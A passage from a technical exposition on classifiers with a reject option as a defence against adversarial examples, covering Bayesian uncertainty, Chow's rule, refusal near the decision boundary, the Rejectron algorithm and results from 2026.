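- The mutual information exceeds H(ε) everywhere outside small balls around those inputs.

The proof divides the input space in two. By continuity, each training input has a ball around it in which the output stays within ε of the right answer, so the network is confident and correct there. Outside the balls, the entropy of p is at least as large as the mutual information, so it exceeds H(ε), which is 0.469 bits for ε = 0.1. This puts p between 0.1 and 0.9, and the network declines to answer. Knowing the rejector doesn't help an attacker, because every input falls into one of the two cases. The argument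 assumes that the true label does not change within a ball.

The fourth assumption already contains most of the conclusion, because it requires the network to be uncertain wherever continuity does not guarantee a correct answer. Gal and Smith state that they do not prove such a network exists.

The share of inputs a network rejects depends on which transformations are built into it. On the two concentric spheres, a network with built-in rotations rejects no ordinary inputs. Without them, it classifies only inputs near its training points. If "near" means within 0.15, half the gap between the spheres, then in 500 dimensions the balls around 50 million training points cover less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ of the inner sphere, and the network would reject practically every input. For photographs, a designer can at least measure the rejection rate on held-out data.

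### How real Bayesian networks behave

Gal and Smith tested the idea on synthetic images of the digits 0, 1 and 4, made by a generator with two latent variables so they could compute the density. Attacks on an ordinary network lowered the density of these images, even when the digits still resembled the originals. They also trained a Bayesian network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that comes close to exact Bayesian inference, and its uncertainty was high where the density was low. An attack of up to 0.2 per pixel changed the answer on 97% of images for the ordinary network and 32% for the Bayesian one. Random noise of the same size changed the answer on 3% and 23%, so the attack on the Bayesian network was not much more effective than noise.

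Dropout, an approximation that randomly switches off units and needs much less computation, left "holes" far from the data where the network showed no uncertainty. By searching the latent codes for these holes, the researchers produced meaningless images that the network classified with over 90% confidence in 76% of attempts, though they made only 15 images. They conclude that the main difficulty with practical Bayesian networks is that uncertainty does not rise fast enough away from the data, which violates the fourth assumption.

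Later tests were less favourable even to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested it on ordinary handwritten digits with an attack budget of 0.3 per pixel. Its accuracy fell from 99.26% to 0.57%, while a non-Bayesian network under the same attack scored 1.10%. The larger budget explains part of the difference from the earlier result. The attack was probably stronger too, because each step followed the averaged prediction of ten sampled networks, whereas Gal and Smith used one newly sampled network per step.

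Refusing the most uncertain inputs did not restore much protection. Feng and colleagues mixed clean and attacked images in equal numbers, refused the most uncertain images first, and averaged the accuracy on accepted images over refusal rates from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random refusal 50%, and the worst possible detector 12.5%. Their attack first caused an error and then lowered the uncertainty. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60% on digits and 41% on clothing, and three approximations that need less computation scored between 18% and 27% on digits. They describe all the methods as failing, which is slightly too harsh given that 60% is better than random refusal. They also re-examined a study by Smith and Gal, in which dropout uncertainty had seemed to help detect attacks on pictures of cats and dogs, and found that the effect disappeared once they corrected errors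 in the code.

Exact inference would not guarantee the fourth assumption either. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, give a counterexample with only two candidate functions, which differ everywhere. Once the data rule out one of them, no uncertainty remains at any input, however far from the data.

Exact inference is possible for infinitely wide networks. If the model's assumptions about how outputs vary together depend only on the distance between inputs, the variance of its prediction is a constant minus something like a density estimate, so uncertainty rises away from the data. Common ReLU architectures do not have this property, and in one test an ordinary digit received more uncertainty than a picture of clothing.

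Better prior knowledge can reduce the uncertainty that a rejector relies on. On periodic data, D'Angelo and Henning found that a model with periodicity built in had about half the test error of one without, but it was also confident far outside the range of the data. Gal and Smith's theorem requires a network to have the right symmetries and be uncertain everywhere else, so a symmetry that holds only on the training data could leave the network confident where it is wrong. D'Angelo and Henning suggest a partial check, which is to sample inputs on which the network is confident and see whether they resemble the training data. An input that doesn't would reveal a hole in the network's uncertainty, but a finite number of samples can't show that there are no holes.

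### Chow's rule

A rejector can also try to estimate the chance of error directly. The ambiguity rule, which refuses inputs with no sufficiently probable class, is known as Chow's rule, and it follows from comparing two costs. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a refusal cost c. Answering with the most probable class has an expected cost of 1 − max P(C|x), so the cheapest policy is to refuse when

$$\max_k P(C_k\mid x) < 1-c .$$

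With c = 0.2, the rule refuses whenever the largest class probability is below 0.8. *Classifiers With a Reject Option for Early Time-Series Classification* (2013) interprets the cost c as the largest chance of error the designer will tolerate on any one input. With two classes, the rule never refuses if c is above ½, because the more probable class is wrong at most half of the time.

Chow's rule and the density rule can give opposite decisions. Suppose two equally common classes lie on a line, each a bell curve of width 1, with centres at 0 and 3, and each rule is set to refuse 12.5% of ordinary inputs.

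| Input | Density | Largest class probability | Density rule | Chow's rule, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (common but ambiguous) | 0.130 | 0.5 | accepts | refuses |
| 6 (rare but clear) | 0.002 | 0.999999 | refuses | accepts |

Without refusals, the best classifier is wrong on 6.7% of inputs. Chow's rule lowers the error rate on accepted inputs to 2.8%. The density rule raises it to 7.6%, because it discards the outer tails, where the classifier is almost always right.

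Rejecting inputs by density helps only to the extent that density is related to the classifier's chance of error. Let p(x) be the input density and e(x) the probability that the classifier is wrong at x. Misclassified inputs have a density proportional to e(x)p(x), and correctly classified inputs have a density proportional to (1 − e(x))p(x). In the ratio of the two, p(x) cancels, leaving a quantity proportional to e(x)/(1 − e(x)), which increases with e(x). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, refusing the inputs with the highest e(x) therefore catches the most errors for any given share of correct answers refused. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) takes up this likelihood-ratio approach and describes changes in the input distribution as an underexplored challenge for it.

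### Confident errors

If a classifier had exact class probabilities, Chow's rule would have no on-manifold adversarial examples to reject. Under Stutz and colleagues' definition, such an example must receive a label other than the most probable one, which a classifier with exact probabilities never gives. The classifier would err only on inherently ambiguous inputs.

Real classifiers have to estimate the probabilities, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes is especially difficult with deep networks. Small errors in the estimates often do no harm. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with c = 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since the rule accepts either way. Confident on-manifold errors, like those networks made on the spheres, involve much larger errors in the estimates. If the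 network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99, its estimated chance of error is 1%, and the rule accepts. The rule can't detect the mistake because it relies only on the network's incorrect estimate.

*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a formula in which the optimal rejector for a classifier scored by cross-entropy, a standard training loss, depends on the divergence between the classifier's probabilities and the true ones. Computing that divergence would require the true probabilities, and a designer who had those could use them to classify inputs directly.

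Chow's rule is easy to check on ordinary data, since a labelled test set gives both the refusal rate and the error rate on accepted inputs. The rule suits data like the Squiggles curves, where more than half of the test errors lay among the 6% of curves nearest the true class boundary. But both rates are averages over ordinary inputs, and an attacker can select inputs that the model misclassifies with high confidence, which the rule accepts.

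### Refusing near the decision boundary

Distance to the classifier's decision boundary can be a more useful basis for abstention than the classifier's confidence. Suppose a classifier is correct at every point within ε/2 of an ordinary input x, and the rejector refuses any input closer than ε/2 to the boundary. Suppose also that an attacker with budget ε finds an input x′ that the rejector accepts. Moving x′ towards x by ε/2 cannot change the classifier's answer, because the boundary is at least that far away. The moved point is within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is correct, so its answer at x′ is also correct. Abstention therefore doubles the distance from x within which the system accepts no misclassified input, from ε/2 to ε.

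Chen and colleagues prove a more general version, in which refusing an alteration smaller than αε also counts as a failure. For two classes and any number δ between 0 and 1, refusing inputs within δε of the boundary gives

$$R^{\text{rej}}_\epsilon(f_\delta,\alpha)\;\le\; R_{\epsilon'}(f^*),\qquad \epsilon'=\max\{(\alpha+\delta)\epsilon,\,(1-\delta)\epsilon\},$$

where f* is the original classifier and f_δ is the one that may refuse. With α = 0 and δ = ½, the original classifier has to withstand only half of the budget, as above. If the system must also answer correctly for alterations up to half of the budget, the best choice is δ = ¼ and the classifier must withstand three quarters. If it may refuse no alteration within the budget, abstention gains nothing.

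Abstaining near the boundary also rejects some ordinary inputs, but few if the classifier is already robust at the smaller distance. The exact distance to a network's boundary is generally hard to compute, so practical versions approximate it. Chen and colleagues used this analysis to develop a defence that, under strong adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, reduced their combined measure of errors and penalized refusals by at least 7.3% compared with existing methods.

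However, Feng and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Tramèr that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, though only with an impractical amount of computation. A claim to detect attacks reliably therefore needs as much evidence as a claim to classify attacked inputs correctly.

### Seeing the test inputs first

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows the attacker to submit any inputs, with no perturbation budget, but the learner sees a large batch of unlabeled test inputs before deciding which to refuse.

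The true labelling rule f must belong to a known class of two-label functions with VC dimension d, which is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The learner receives n labelled examples from the ordinary distribution P and picks a function h from the class that fits them all. Nature then draws n ordinary test inputs z, and the attacker replaces as many as it likes, knowing h, the training data and the learner's algorithm. The learner receives the altered batch x̃ and chooses what to refuse. With probability at least 1 − δ,

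$$\text{errors on } \tilde x \le \epsilon^*,\qquad \text{refusals on } z\le\epsilon^*,\qquad \epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta .$$

The first quantity is the share of the altered batch that the learner accepts and gets wrong. The second is the share of the original batch that it would refuse. With d = 10 and a million examples, both are at most about 2%.

There is no useful limit on refusals in the altered batch, because an attacker could replace every input with something unlike any training example, and the learner should then refuse them all. If the attacker replaces a share s of the batch, the learner refuses at most ε* + s of it.

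The Rejectron algorithm searches the class for a function c that agrees with the trained classifier h on every training example but disagrees with it on still-accepted test inputs making up more than a fraction ε of the batch. It rejects every input on which c and h disagree, then repeats the search until no such function remains. At that point, h's errors on accepted inputs make up at most a fraction ε of the batch, because otherwise the true rule f would itself be such a function. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. Ordinary inputs are rarely rejected because the rejected region contains no training examples, and a region defined by so few functions of limited complexity is unlikely to miss all n training examples while containing many new ordinary inputs.

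The designer can trade errors against refusals. If the limit on errors is ε, the limit on refusals is about 2d log₂(2n)/(nε), so in the same example, lowering the error limit to 0.5% raises the refusal limit to 8.4%. When test inputs come from P, error falls roughly as d/n, but here both limits fall only as √(d/n), and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can do better for every class. Halving both limits takes about four times as many training examples and test inputs.

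The impossibility result for tests of single inputs does not apply to Rejectron. That result requires the test to be fixed before the foreign distribution is constructed to match its scores, but Rejectron constructs its test after the foreign inputs arrive. Rejectron also has an easier task, since it may accept foreign inputs that h labels correctly.

This helps on the concentric spheres, where a density rule cannot separate errors from correct answers. Suppose the class is all ellipsoids with fixed axes, which have 500 coefficients and a VC dimension of 500. With 50 million training points and as many test inputs, ε* is 2.3%. Even if the attacker filled the whole batch with errors on the spheres, the learner would accept at most 2.3% of them and refuse at most 2.3% of ordinary points.

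### An experiment with repeated errors

An attacker who has found one error can submit it many times. Each copy looks ordinary on its own, so the attack can be detected only by looking at the whole batch. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this attack on eight handwritten lower-case letters. For each letter, they took the first image that a classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies, changing one pixel in each by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels. These copies made up half of the test set.

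They then trained a second model to distinguish training images from test images, and refused whatever clearly belonged to the test set. With a suitable threshold, this simplified version of their method had a low error rate and refused few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a network with a built-in reject option that evaluates each image separately, refused 21% of ordinary letters and 24% of the test set containing the copies. Its reported error rate on that set was 76.78%. Half the set was ordinary letters, on which it made almost no errors, so this figure cannot be the rate for the whole set and probably refers to the copies alone. On upper-case letters, a more natural change, SelectiveNet's error rate was only 0.81%.

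The guarantee is harder to use outside such experiments. It assumes that the true rule belongs to the chosen class and stays the same between training and testing, which a designer cannot verify from unlabelled inputs. For large neural networks, d is usually so large that ε* exceeds 100%. The system must also wait for a batch, although Goldwasser and colleagues note that a detector of offensive images could answer at once and review its decisions daily. A designer can estimate the refusal rate directly from held-out ordinary data, but the system will refuse inputs more often from people missing from the training data. In such cases, Goldwasser and colleagues advise collecting more diverse data.

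### Results from 2026

Rejectron has to find the function in a class that makes the fewest errors on a dataset, which is intractable even for some very simple classes. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that accepting or refusing the whole test set at once is no easier than refusing single inputs if the training distribution can be anything, because any efficient method for the first task can be converted into one for the second. Both tasks are therefore probably intractable even for classifiers that divide the space with one flat cut. An efficient method does exist for these classifiers if the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the test set.

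*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the approach to imitation learning, where a system copies an expert's behaviour and may hand control back to the expert when its environment changes.

Assumptions about the training distribution also make the problem easier. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives faster algorithms for training inputs known to follow, for example, a Gaussian distribution. The method repeatedly finds a region that holds a far larger share of the test inputs than of the training inputs, and abstains on inputs there. "Chow" in the title refers to Chow parameters, averages of a classifier's output multiplied by simple polynomials, and not to Chow's rule.

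Their guarantee also covers the realistic case in which no function in the class fits perfectly. If the learner may refuse a share η of ordinary inputs, its accepted errors on the test distribution are at most

$$\lambda_{\text{test}}+\frac{1}{\eta}\Big(\lambda_{\text{train}}+\min_{f}\mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(f)\Big)+\epsilon,$$

where the λ's are the error rates of the function that does best on training and test data combined. Dividing by η makes small imperfections expensive. If both terms in the brackets are 0.1%, they add up to 4% to the limit on errors when the learner may refuse 5% of ordinary inputs, and up to 20% when it may refuse only 1%.
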